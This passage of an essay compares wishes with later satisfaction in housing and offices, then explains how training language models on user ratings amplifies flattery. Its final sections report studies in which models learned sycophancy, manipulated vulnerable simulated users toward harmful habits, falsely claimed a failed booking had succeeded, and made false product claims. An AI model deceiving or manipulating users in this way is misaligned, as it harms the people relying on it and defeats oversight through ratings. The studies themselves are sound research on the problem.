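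Some conflicts are harder to settle because the same feature helps one group and hurts the other. The corridor-side bathrooms at Tunbridge Wells gave patients a view of the valley but blocked the nurses' view of them. In Adelaide, patients often shut their doors for privacy, which stopped nurses from checking on them as they walked past. Counting hours spent on the ward would favour the patients, who are there day and night and outnumber the staff, but a typical patient leaves after a few days, while a nurse may work there for years.

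Nurses want to see patients partly for the patients' sake, so that they can notice when someone has stopped breathing properly or is about to fall. Patients who are confused or very ill have the most to gain from being visible to nurses, but all three research teams largely left them out of the patient surveys and interviews. Maben and colleagues could not interview patients with dementia or delirium, Pruijsten and colleagues excluded patients with documented cognitive impairment, and nurses in Adelaide nominated patients who were well enough to take part. A majority of patients who can answer questions may therefore prefer a design that is worse for those who cannot. Nurses can speak for those patients, although they also have their own reasons for wanting shorter walks and more company.

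According to NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Providing better care, privacy, dignity and comfort for patients*, every hospital built under the government's New Hospital Programme will give each inpatient a private bedroom and bathroom. Its fact sheet, *Hospital 2.0 Design Single Room Care Benefits*, says single rooms will bring fewer infections, lower mortality, shorter stays and greater efficiency if digital technology supports them. Maben and colleagues had found no strong economic or safety reason to build only single rooms. Their study of four wards in one hospital was too small to rule out such benefits, but privacy and comfort remain the better-supported reasons for single rooms.

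Tunbridge Wells has since moved slightly toward shared rooms. Donetto and colleagues report that the hospital converted its board room and some offices into a ward with nine four-bed bays and two single rooms. It may have chosen bays only because they fitted the space better.

### Taking down office walls

Nurses lost contact with colleagues when walls went up around their patients. Office workers have had problems with the removal of walls. Employers who remove them save floor space and often expect the change to make staff communicate more and feel more satisfied. Kim and de Dear (2013) tested this expectation in *Workspace satisfaction*, using 42,764 CBE survey responses from 303 office buildings.

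In one study, people in open-plan offices were no more satisfied with how easily they could interact with colleagues than people in private offices. Few people in either were dissatisfied with it, so employers were trying to solve a problem that most staff did not have. Privacy was a much bigger problem. Almost 60% of people in cubicles were dissatisfied with sound privacy, the ability to avoid overhearing others and being overheard, compared with 18% in private offices.

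Partitions gave people more visual privacy but did not improve sound privacy. People in open offices with few or no partitions were slightly less unhappy about noise than people in cubicles. Kim and de Dear suggest that a noise is less disturbing when people can see where it comes from.

To compare the benefits of open-plan offices with their drawbacks, Kim and de Dear classed the people who worked in them as satisfied, dissatisfied or in between on each of 15 aspects of their workspace. They then estimated how much being satisfied or dissatisfied with one aspect raised or lowered the overall rating, with the other aspects held constant. The overall rating ran from −3 to +3.

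| Answer | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfied with ease of interaction | +0.21 |
| Dissatisfied with noise | −0.41 |
| Dissatisfied with sound privacy | −0.20 |
| Dissatisfied with visual privacy | −0.46 |

A person who gives all four answers would rate the workspace 0.86 points lower than someone in the middle group on each. But not everyone in an open-plan office gives all four. For someone whose only complaint is sound privacy, good interaction would roughly offset it (0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01). Dissatisfaction with the amount of space has a larger effect than any of these, lowering the overall rating by 0.79. An employer who uses an open-plan layout to fit in more desks may therefore do more harm by crowding people than by removing the walls.

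These comparisons are between different people at one time. Senior staff may be more likely to have private offices and to be content for other reasons, and the database did not record the type of work for 75% of respondents. Studies of people who moved are more convincing on this point. Kim and de Dear cite several in which staff who went from enclosed to more open offices became less satisfied, lost privacy or found it harder to concentrate, and did not get used to the change.

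### Taking away the desks

In an activity-based workplace, people have no desk of their own and move between quiet zones, meeting rooms and open areas depending on their task. *Individual determinants of satisfaction with the work environment after relocation* (Wijk, Bergsten and colleagues, 2023) followed a move to such workplaces at two offices of a Swedish government agency. The same 422 people answered three months before the move and nine months after it, so turnover can't explain the results as it might in Rotterdam. But they were only 40% of those invited.

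On average, people became less satisfied with the workplace design, the physical environment and the psychosocial environment, even though a project group had planned the space around everyone's needs and the agency had explained the new rules in advance.

How people's ratings of their workplace design changed after the move depended a good deal on the type of office they had left. Those from private or shared offices had rated their old workplace design 5.6 out of 7, and those from open-plan offices 4.3. The first group therefore had more to lose, as did the academics at De Montfort University who had to leave their private offices. After adjusting for age, gender, education and position, Wijk and colleagues found that the change in rating was about 1.7 points less unfavourable for people from open-plan offices than for those from private or shared ones.

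People's satisfaction with the old design barely predicted their satisfaction with the new one (the correlation was 0.02). People who had loved their private offices and hated losing them may have offset the easily pleased, who would tend to like both designs. An employer who surveys staff before a move can learn what is wrong with the present office, but not who will be unhappy in the next one.

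Managers' satisfaction with the design fell about 1.2 points less than other employees' did. Wijk and colleagues suggest that managers may find it easier to supervise people and hand out work without walls in the way. The study included only 34 managers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the difference holds elsewhere, managers who judge a new office by their own experience will tend to rate it more highly than their staff do.

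Wijk and colleagues did not measure expectations, so the employees may have foreseen all of this. People who correctly predict that they will dislike a new office have not made a forecasting error. Their employer may have misjudged their reaction, or may have known they would dislike the office and wanted it anyway because it was cheaper.

Preparing employees for a move can make them more satisfied with how it is handled. *Implementation of Activity-Based Workplaces (ABW)* compared 439 employees who joined preparatory activities with 260 who did not. Those who took part became more satisfied with the office rules and with the information and support they received, and the gain was larger for people who attended more activities. However, keener employees may have been more likely to attend. Employees can also be satisfied with how their employer handled the move and still be unable to concentrate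 in the new office.

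## When a gap between wish and satisfaction is not a mistake

The Swedish employees who lost their desks became less satisfied because of their employer's decision. People sometimes knowingly make decisions that lower their own satisfaction, as when a couple moves to a noisier house so that a grandmother can live with them. An architect who talked them out of the move would raise their satisfaction but do them a disservice.

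Some people give up satisfaction for independence, like an old man who would rather struggle with the stairs at home than be comfortable in a care home. Others want an address that impresses their colleagues, or a house to leave to their children. A low satisfaction rating later doesn't show that these wishes were mistaken, because they weren't predictions of how the person would feel.

### Choosing the less happy option

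*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested how often people would choose something they expected to make them less happy. The researchers questioned 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. They presented 13 imaginary scenarios, each with two options, and asked which option people thought they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Most people answered both questions, but some answered only one so that the researchers could check whether seeing both affected the answers.

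In the housing scenario, Benjamin and colleagues described two nearly identical apartments in a new town. One cost about 20% of the person's income and was a 45-minute drive from work, and the other cost about 40% and was ten minutes away. These are the results for that scenario and five others. The student figures leave out people who expected to be equally happy with either option.

| Scenario | Who answered | Choice matched expected happiness | Most common mismatch |
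|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | Neither direction clearly more common |
| Low rent or short commute | Patients | 84% | 11% chose low rent but expected to be happier with the short commute |
| Friend's birthday or concert | Students | 78% | 15% chose the birthday but expected to be happier at the concert |
| More sleep or more pay | Students | 75% | 23% chose the pay but expected to be happier with the sleep |
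| Selective college or sociable one | Students | 75% | 22% chose the selective college but expected to be happier at the other |
| Interesting internship or useful one | Students | 62% | 35% chose the useful one but expected to be happier in the other |

Across all the samples, the two answers matched 83% of the time. Bad forecasts can't explain the mismatches, because people based both answers on the same beliefs about the future. The mismatches also usually ran in one direction, so carelessness can't explain most of them. In the sleep scenario, only 1% of students had the opposite mismatch, choosing the sleep while expecting to be happier with the pay.

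The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. When Benjamin and colleagues held expected happiness constant, the aspects that best predicted choices were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. Happiness still mattered far more. A one-point rise in expected happiness on a seven-point scale went with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for purpose and 0.06 for status. But the other aspects mattered more in important decisions than in less important ones. In the internship scenario, expected happiness alone explained 24% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%.

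People rarely gave up happiness for posterity. In one scenario, students imagined being painters who could earn $40,000 a year and be famous after their death, or earn $60,000 and be forgotten. Of these students, 8% chose the fame although they expected the money to make them happier, and about 17% did the opposite. Leaving a house to one's children may be different, but the study gives little reason to think many clients would make a large sacrifice to do so.

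All these choices were hypothetical, and asking both questions together seems to have exaggerated the disagreement. The share of people favouring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each. Christopher Hsee, who helped to identify distinction bias, interprets such mismatches as mistakes. In his view, when choosing, people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. Some of the students who chose the better-paid job may have made that mistake, but it is a less likely explanation for those who chose the birthday dinner.

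### The claim to decide for oneself

People also have a claim to run their own lives, even if they run them badly. The old man may be wrong about how lonely he will be, but it is his home and his old age. This claim is weaker when the choice affects someone else. Parents choose a house for children who have no say, and the planners at Tunbridge Wells chose single rooms for nurses who mostly wanted something different.

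An architect can respect this claim and still tell the family how earlier clients fared, because that doesn't interfere with its choice. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good, as the architect would by secretly shrinking the family's garden. The case is less clear if the architect puts a small garden in the first drawing, expecting that the family won't bother to change it. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler defend this kind of steering, which they call libertarian paternalism, because people remain free to choose otherwise. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* objects that it relies on highly idealised preferences, which planners can't use in practice. The architect would have to know which garden the family would want if it reasoned perfectly.

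People may also choose something different from what they would like someone else to choose for them. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, who splits a sum of money equally because she would feel responsible for an unequal split. She would prefer a third party to give her everything, but she would feel responsible for that too if she were asked to choose it. Similarly, a mother may offer the grandmother the best bedroom and be privately glad if the plan puts the grandmother downstairs instead. A wish can therefore show what someone is willing to be responsible for, which is not always what they most want to happen.

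### What living in the house adds

The case for lived satisfaction starts from the fact that people know a house better after living in it. When the family asked for a detached house, it had only visited such houses. Five years later it knows the drive to work, the heating bills and the sound of the neighbours' dog.

People also justify many of their wishes by the satisfaction they expect. Benjamin and colleagues found that expected happiness predicted choices better than the other eleven aspects combined. If the father wants a garden only because he thinks he will enjoy it, and he doesn't, he has lost his reason for wanting it, so he can't say the wish deserves respect regardless of how he feels. But the mother wanted a garden so that her children could play outside. She will learn more from whether they do than from her own satisfaction rating.

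The family knows what the house is like from living in it, but it remembers the flat as it was five years ago and has never lived in the terraced house. It can therefore be disappointed with the house and rate it 6 without knowing whether anything else would have been better.

### Wanting little because one has little

A wish and a satisfaction rating can both mislead even when they agree. Suppose a tenant has lived for fifteen years in a damp flat with one working radiator. She asks the landlord for a second radiator, gets it, and rates the flat 8. As she expected, she is satisfied, but neither her request nor her rating reveals that the flat is still damp.

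Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes them as preferences people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or possible. Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and concludes they are sour. Elster's objection, as Breakey explains it, is that such preferences aren't autonomous, because the fox never decided to dislike grapes. If the tenant stopped wanting dry walls in the same way, there is less reason to respect her wish as her own decision.

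Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with how badly off such people are. Nussbaum describes women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. She argues that satisfying preferences deformed by poverty or oppression does not make someone's life go well. The objection applies to satisfaction as much as to wishes, and LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* calls it a common reason for not equating wellbeing with happiness.

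High ratings from people in poor housing are hard to interpret. Jansen found that people tend to rate what they have more highly than people who lack it do, even when they would prefer something else. A contented tenant may have stopped noticing the damp, or she may accept it because she likes her neighbours and the low rent. She may also dislike it intensely but have asked for a radiator because she thought the landlord would refuse anything larger. In that case she has adapted her request but not her preferences.

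The families in Iquique chose a bathtub over a water heater because they were poor, but nothing suggests that they had stopped wanting hot water. Their choice shows which of the two they needed more on their budget. An official who later cited it as proof that poor families don't care about hot water would be mistaking a choice between two options for a full account of what they wanted.

Outsiders can also do harm by dismissing people's contentment. In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader warns that defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy makes it especially easy to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. She prefers a definition based on wellbeing that allows for differences between cultures. Critics of Nussbaum similarly worry that others may wrongly attribute disabled people's satisfaction with their lives to low expectations. For example, a wheelchair user may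 be happy in a bungalow without having reluctantly given up on a house with stairs.

In *Ethically speaking, what is the most reasonable way of evaluating housing outcomes?*, Foye (2020) proposes judging housing by people's effective freedom to do and feel the things they have reason to value in their homes and neighbourhoods. Residents would generally decide what those things are by discussing them with critics and experts. For the damp flat, this would mean asking whether the tenant can keep warm, sleep and have visitors, as well as whether she is satisfied. She could also learn from the discussion what dry flats nearby cost to rent. But someone who expects little may ask for little in a meeting too, especially if the landlord is there.

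Investigators can get some evidence by offering the tenant a dry flat in the same street at the same rent. If she turns it down, she probably has a good reason to stay. If she accepts at once, her satisfaction rating of 8 mostly reflected her lack of alternatives. Even if she stays, the mould can make a child's asthma worse, so someone should measure the damp whatever she says about it.

### What people would want if they knew

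Informed preferences are what people would want if they knew what living with each option is like. Following them works well for the father who turned out to dislike gardening. He wanted a garden because of a false belief, and without it he would have chosen a terrace.

It works less well when experience changes the person judging. Suppose the mother, after some years in each home, would rate them as follows.

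| | Her rating of the flat | Her rating of the house |
|---|---|---|
| After five more years in the flat | 7 | 6 |
| After five years in the house | 6 | 7 |

Suppose a woman is choosing between a flat, where she would come to like cafés and short journeys, and a house, where she would come to like quiet. Either way, she would know all the facts about the other home and still prefer her own. "What she would want if she knew" therefore has two answers, depending on which home she lives in.

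Averaging the ratings gives each home 6.5, so the average doesn't favor either one. Counting each year of her life equally doesn't help either, because if she moves to the house, she will have more years as someone who prefers houses. Whichever home she chooses would therefore have more years in its favor. Renting a house for a year would help her find out about the drive to work, but it might also begin the change in her that the trial was supposed to inform her about.

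Theorists sometimes respond to adaptive preferences by counting a preference only if the person would hold it with full information, after careful reflection and perhaps after a fairer upbringing. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* points out that such requirements add to the worry that policymakers will override what people actually want. A tenant who can check whether an official has recorded her wish correctly has no way to check what a better-informed version of her would have said.

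### Preferences as evidence

The same problems arise in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers in the field and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, except in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one value off against another.

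Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. The mother, for example, wanted a yard so that the family could be together in the evening. A system that treats the yard as the goal will keep pursuing it after it has stopped serving that purpose. People may also have no settled preference between options that are too different to compare, such as living near old friends and living with a grandmother. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences can deal with changes that come from learning. But they think informed preferences can't deal with changes in people's values, or with preferences that adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

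Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead meet the standards appropriate to their role, which for a general assistant means being a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants. When a person's immediate request conflicts with their underlying values, it gives priority to the values, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. In a hard choice, it helps the person understand the options without claiming to know which is best. Architects work somewhat like this. A good architect refuses to leave out a fire escape however much the client dislikes it, and explains what a three-metre gap will look like, but doesn't decide whether the grandmother should move in.

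A defender of preferences can point out that much of this standard depends on preferences. An assistant can't help the family design a house without finding out what they want, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it would still have to learn each user's preferences, which they treat as information about what matters.

The defender can also use a distinction that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw between the procedure someone follows and the standard that makes an outcome right. Satisfying informed preferences could be the standard, and the rules for a good assistant could be the best procedure for meeting it. A good architect would then warn clients about the neighbours because the clients would want to know. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defends such a standard against several objections, including that nobody can feasibly reconstruct what people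 would want if informed, though it accepts that significant difficulties remain. It is about human welfare and was not written as a reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

This reply seems right about the father and his garden. It works less well for the mother, whose two equally informed preferences conflict. An assistant could still follow Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standard by telling her that each home may change what she likes and leaving the choice to her. Their proposal is therefore more useful as guidance, even if informed preferences explain much of why the guidance is sound.

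But somebody has to set the standards for the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate them, and people who have learned to expect little may negotiate badly. A role standard can also become an excuse for paternalism. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational AI should put users' interests first, as a lawyer must put a client's first, and acknowledges that such a system may sometimes act against what users say they want. It says the system should advise users without becoming a moral authority. *Position* notes that heavy-handed guidance can also provoke resistance, but that choices guided only by self-interest don't necessarily improve people's lives.

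### Would they still want it?

When a house disappoints a family, it helps to ask whether they would still have wanted it if they had known how satisfied they would be. If not, the wish was a mistake based on a bad forecast. If so, they made a sacrifice, because they wanted something else enough to accept being less satisfied.

The family can answer with an amount instead of a yes or no. Suppose it would rate its old flat 6.5 today and says it would have moved for the grandmother's sake if it could expect at least 5.5 in the house. It is then willing to give up one point of satisfaction for her.

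| Rating of the house | What the rating means |
|---|---|
| Above 6.5 | The house may disappoint, but the family is more satisfied than it would be in the flat |
| From 5.5 to 6.5 | The family is no more satisfied than in the flat, but stands by its wish |
| Below 5.5 | The family would have withdrawn its wish |

The family expected to rate the house 8 but rates it 6, a forecasting error of two points. It is also half a point less satisfied than it would be in the flat. It would still have moved had it forecast correctly, so the error did not lead it to the wrong decision. Another family with the same ratings that cared only about its own satisfaction would have stayed in the flat had it forecast correctly, so the same error did lead that family to the wrong decision.

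The 6.5 is only an estimate, because nobody can observe how the family would feel if it had stayed. The family's answer may also depend on when someone asks. After five years of loan payments, it has reasons to say it would do the same again, and Gilbert and Ebert's experiments suggest that people grow fonder of choices they can't undo. An architect should therefore ask before the family commits: "Suppose you end up no happier there than you are now. Would you still want it?" This is better than quoting the average disappointment of German home buyers, because most families will assume it applies to somebody else.

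Benjamin and colleagues asked their students a related question about any choices they had made that went against their own predictions of happiness. Only 7% said such choices were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. These students already expected to be less happy, so most seem to have accepted the sacrifice. None had yet lived with the result, and the share who expected regret suggests that some might change their minds once they had.

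The test works for the father, who would drop the garden, and for the couple who took in the grandmother. It can't tell us which version of the mother to ask. It also misses the problem in the damp flat, because the tenant correctly predicted how satisfied she would be. The question for her is whether she would still ask only for a radiator if the landlord were willing to fix the walls.

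## What a system learns when it is trained on requests and ratings

Suppose the tenant in the damp flat asks an AI assistant to write to her landlord about a second radiator. The assistant writes a polite, persuasive letter, and she gives it a thumbs-up, although the flat is still damp. Developers train assistants on huge numbers of judgements like hers, so the assistants learn to produce what users rate highly, even when those ratings are mistaken.

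### From comparisons to a score

The judgements usually come as comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two replies, A and B. To turn these choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each reply a reward r and assumes that the rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

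If the rewards are equal, the rater picks A half the time. The rater picks A 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher and 95% of the time if it is three points higher. Developers adjust the reward model until it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices raters actually made.

They then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

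KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's replies have drifted from the starting model's. The number β sets the price of drifting. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange replies that no rater has seen and that the reward model scores badly wrong. If the training worked perfectly, the result would be

new chance of a reply = starting chance × e^(r/β) ÷ Z,

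where Z is whatever number makes the chances add up to 1. When one reply's reward is a point higher than another's, the odds between them shift in its favour by a factor of e^(1/β). That is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 0.2.

These formulas include the user's request only as the text that the replies answer. They have no term for whether the request was wise, so a request's foolishness affects training only if the rater notices it and marks the reply down.

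### Why training enlarges an error

Suppose the family asks an assistant whether to commission the large detached house. The assistant could honestly warn them about the drive to work and suggest renting a similar house first, a reply worth 2 points to them. Or it could flatter them by congratulating them on finding their dream home. The flattering reply has a true value of −1, because they go ahead unprepared, but it raises their expectations by 4 points. If the family rates each reply by its true value plus the increase in expectations, the honest reply gets 2 and the flattering one gets 3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer the flattering reply about 73% of the time. If they could judge by true value alone, they would prefer the honest one 95% of the time.

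The raised expectations do harm only because the two replies raise them by different amounts. If both replies raised them by 4, the ratings would be 6 and 3, and the honest reply would win as often as it should. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that adding the same error to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

A third possible reply is vague, has a value of 0 and raises no expectations. If the starting model gives the vague reply 60% of the time, the honest one 39% and the flattering one 1%, the formula for the new chances gives these results, where a smaller β means harder training.

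| β | Vague | Honest | Flattering | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 16% | 78% | 5% | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 2.11 | 1.49 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 42% | 58% | 2.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 21% | 79% | 2.79 | −0.38 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces vague replies with honest ones. Harder training replaces honest replies with flattering ones, until users are worse off than with the untrained model. Someone who watched only the ratings would see steady improvement. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a bad reply with an initial probability of 2% becomes more likely because it has the highest score.

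A design brief can contain the same error without enlarging it. If a family overrates the detached house and the architect builds it, the family is disappointed by about as much as it was mistaken. The architect makes only a few drawings for one client, whereas training searches a vast number of possible replies and favours those with the highest ratings, which tend to include the ones that raters overrate most. The resulting habit then affects replies to every user. To have the same effect, an architect would have to show thousands of drawings to thousands of clients, record which ones pleased them, and never check whether they liked living in the finished houses.

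### More comparisons help only so much

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "true" judge and trained smaller reward models on its choices. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n replies and the small reward model picks its favourite. They found that the true score followed

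true score = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. The score rises until d reaches a/(2b) and then falls. They fitted this curve to data with up to 1,000 replies per request, and it went on to predict the results with up to 60,000. In a separate set of reinforcement learning experiments, they added a KL penalty, which had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not improve the true score that the model could reach at a given distance from its starting point.

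Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves and vary equally. Then, on average, half of any gain in the learned score is a gain in the true score. The chosen reply tends to be worse than its learned score suggests, but training harder on that score still doesn't lower the average true score. Some home buyers may be disappointed for the same reason. People tend to buy the house they rate highest, which is often one they overrate, even if they don't overrate houses in general. For the true score to fall, the errors must be larger among the kinds of replies that training favours, as they are with flattery.

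Collecting more comparisons improves the reward model, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement M comparisons can support. In their model the gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K)),

where K is the amount of drift that developers allow. More drift is therefore useful only up to about log M, and beyond that the model risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies that when comparisons are the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising their number to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

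Both studies treat the judge's verdict as the truth. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn almost exactly how people rate replies. But in the flattery example, even a perfect reward model would give the honest reply 2 and the flattering one 3, because those are the family's real ratings, and only better judgements could correct those scores.

### When raters favour agreement

Whether training makes flattery more common depends on how raters judge it against the alternatives. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the case where a user expresses a false belief and the model either agrees with it or corrects it. They proved that training increases agreement exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones, where r is a reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the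 original model. For light training, the condition is that agreeing replies have the higher average reward.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when its average reward is lower than that of correction, because strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. Overall, they choose agreement 54% of the time. But in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose agreement, which is +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth. The average is −0.09, so light training would slightly reduce agreement.

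Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies got a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So the same training can make an assistant more honest on some subjects and more flattering on others.

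Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. If the family's assistant could give only the honest or the flattering reply, the penalty would be 1 point, which would make the two replies' rewards equal. Training would then neither increase nor reduce the share of flattering replies. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and hard training could exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the raters'.

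They also conjecture that assistants become more flattering when the person who wrote the request rates the replies, because that person may share the mistake. If so, hired labellers have the advantage of not being attached to what was requested, though they may not know what the user needs.

Averages across users can hide the ones whom training harms most. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations about personal problems, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Mixing in safety training did little to stop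 such behaviour. Using another AI system to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice.

In another of their simulations, users asked the model to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a poor rating when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A user who rated the conversation after discovering that there was no ticket would presumably have been less satisfied.

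### Foresight and hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trace such failures to when developers ask for the rating. A reply's usefulness often depends on what the user does with it afterwards, so a person who rates it straight away has to predict the outcome, and the reply itself can influence that prediction. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by how they imagine it will turn out, and that ordinary reward models fail to capture this.

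Liang and colleagues write the user's utility after the conversation as

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the person does, r is how good that is for them given their preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later outcomes less weight. Let EU(s, z) be the utility to expect if the true state of the world is s and the conversation has left the person in the state of mind z. Then

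- foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states of the world that the person believes in after the conversation
- hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that a separate model of the world considers likely.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and getting one is worth 1 to them while buying the wrong set is worth −1. A chatbot assures them that a certain set has 8K, so they are 95% sure that it does and buy it. The foresight value, calculated from the customer's belief, is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. But the shop's records show that the set isn't 8K, so the hindsight value is −1. The customer's belief leads them to buy the set whichever value is used, but it affects how well the purchase seems to turn out only when the foresight value is used.

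Letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A world model, which here is another language model with access to the product information, then reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement. The evaluator judges the chatbot only after that. The world model isn't given the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by making misleading ones.

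The world model doesn't have to be very good. In one experiment, training on immediate ratings gave the chatbot a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. When training used simulated consequences, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model was also used as the world model. The evaluator in these experiments was also a language model.

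Liang and colleagues also prove that judgements approach those of a perfectly informed evaluator as the period of hindsight gets longer. How long that period must be depends on what the person is choosing. A customer learns within an hour whether a screen is 8K. But if each year in a house counts for 90% as much as the year before, the first five years make up only 41% of the total weight.

### The television study

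Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. They had trained one on immediate ratings and the other on simulated hindsight, fitting both language models directly to comparisons without a separate reward model. Each participant saw three products with their features hidden and received a requirement, such as an 8K screen. They could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

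Liang and colleagues assigned a utility of −1 to a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 to buying nothing. For a purchase that met the requirement, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
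|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a company that relied on them would have no reason to choose the better chatbot. Learning the outcome lowered the first chatbot's average rating by more than a point and barely changed the second's. On average, people who used the first chatbot were worse off than if they had bought nothing.

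*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined how such chatbots mislead people. It compared one model's claims about the cheapest product before and after training on immediate satisfaction. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the share of replies claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the model had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's claims had also diverged from its beliefs, as estimated from its answers to multiple-choice questions, so it had not simply become confused. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so current assistants may have quite different rates, but the incentive to make such claims doesn't depend on a model's size.

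The study of 200 people is good evidence that a short delay can correct false beliefs about a product. It can't show whether the requirement for an 8K screen was worth having, because participants did not choose that requirement and the utility score measured only whether they met it cheaply. They never used the television at home, so they could not discover that 8K looks just like 4K from the sofa. In Odermatt and Stutzer's terms, the hindsight in this study corrects false beliefs about what will happen but not about what one likes.

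To apply the method to the family's house, a world model would have to simulate both how bad the traffic is and whether the father enjoys gardening. It could look up the traffic, but it would have to predict the father's feelings, and its prediction might be no better than his own. Simulated hindsight is therefore most useful for matters of fact and least useful for predicting feelings, which an architect would most like to ask about from somebody who has lived in such a house for years.

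Even on matters of fact, a rating depends on which outcomes the rater sees. Liang and colleagues describe a simulated customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and called it the only suitable option, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. During training, evaluators had learned only about the product the customer bought, so they could not penalize a false claim like this one. The family's rating of its house has the same gap, because the family never lived in the terraced house. Liang and colleagues also tried giving evaluators information about every product. This is easy for a shop with three dishwashers, but no such information exists about lives that nobody has lived.

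### Waiting for real satisfaction

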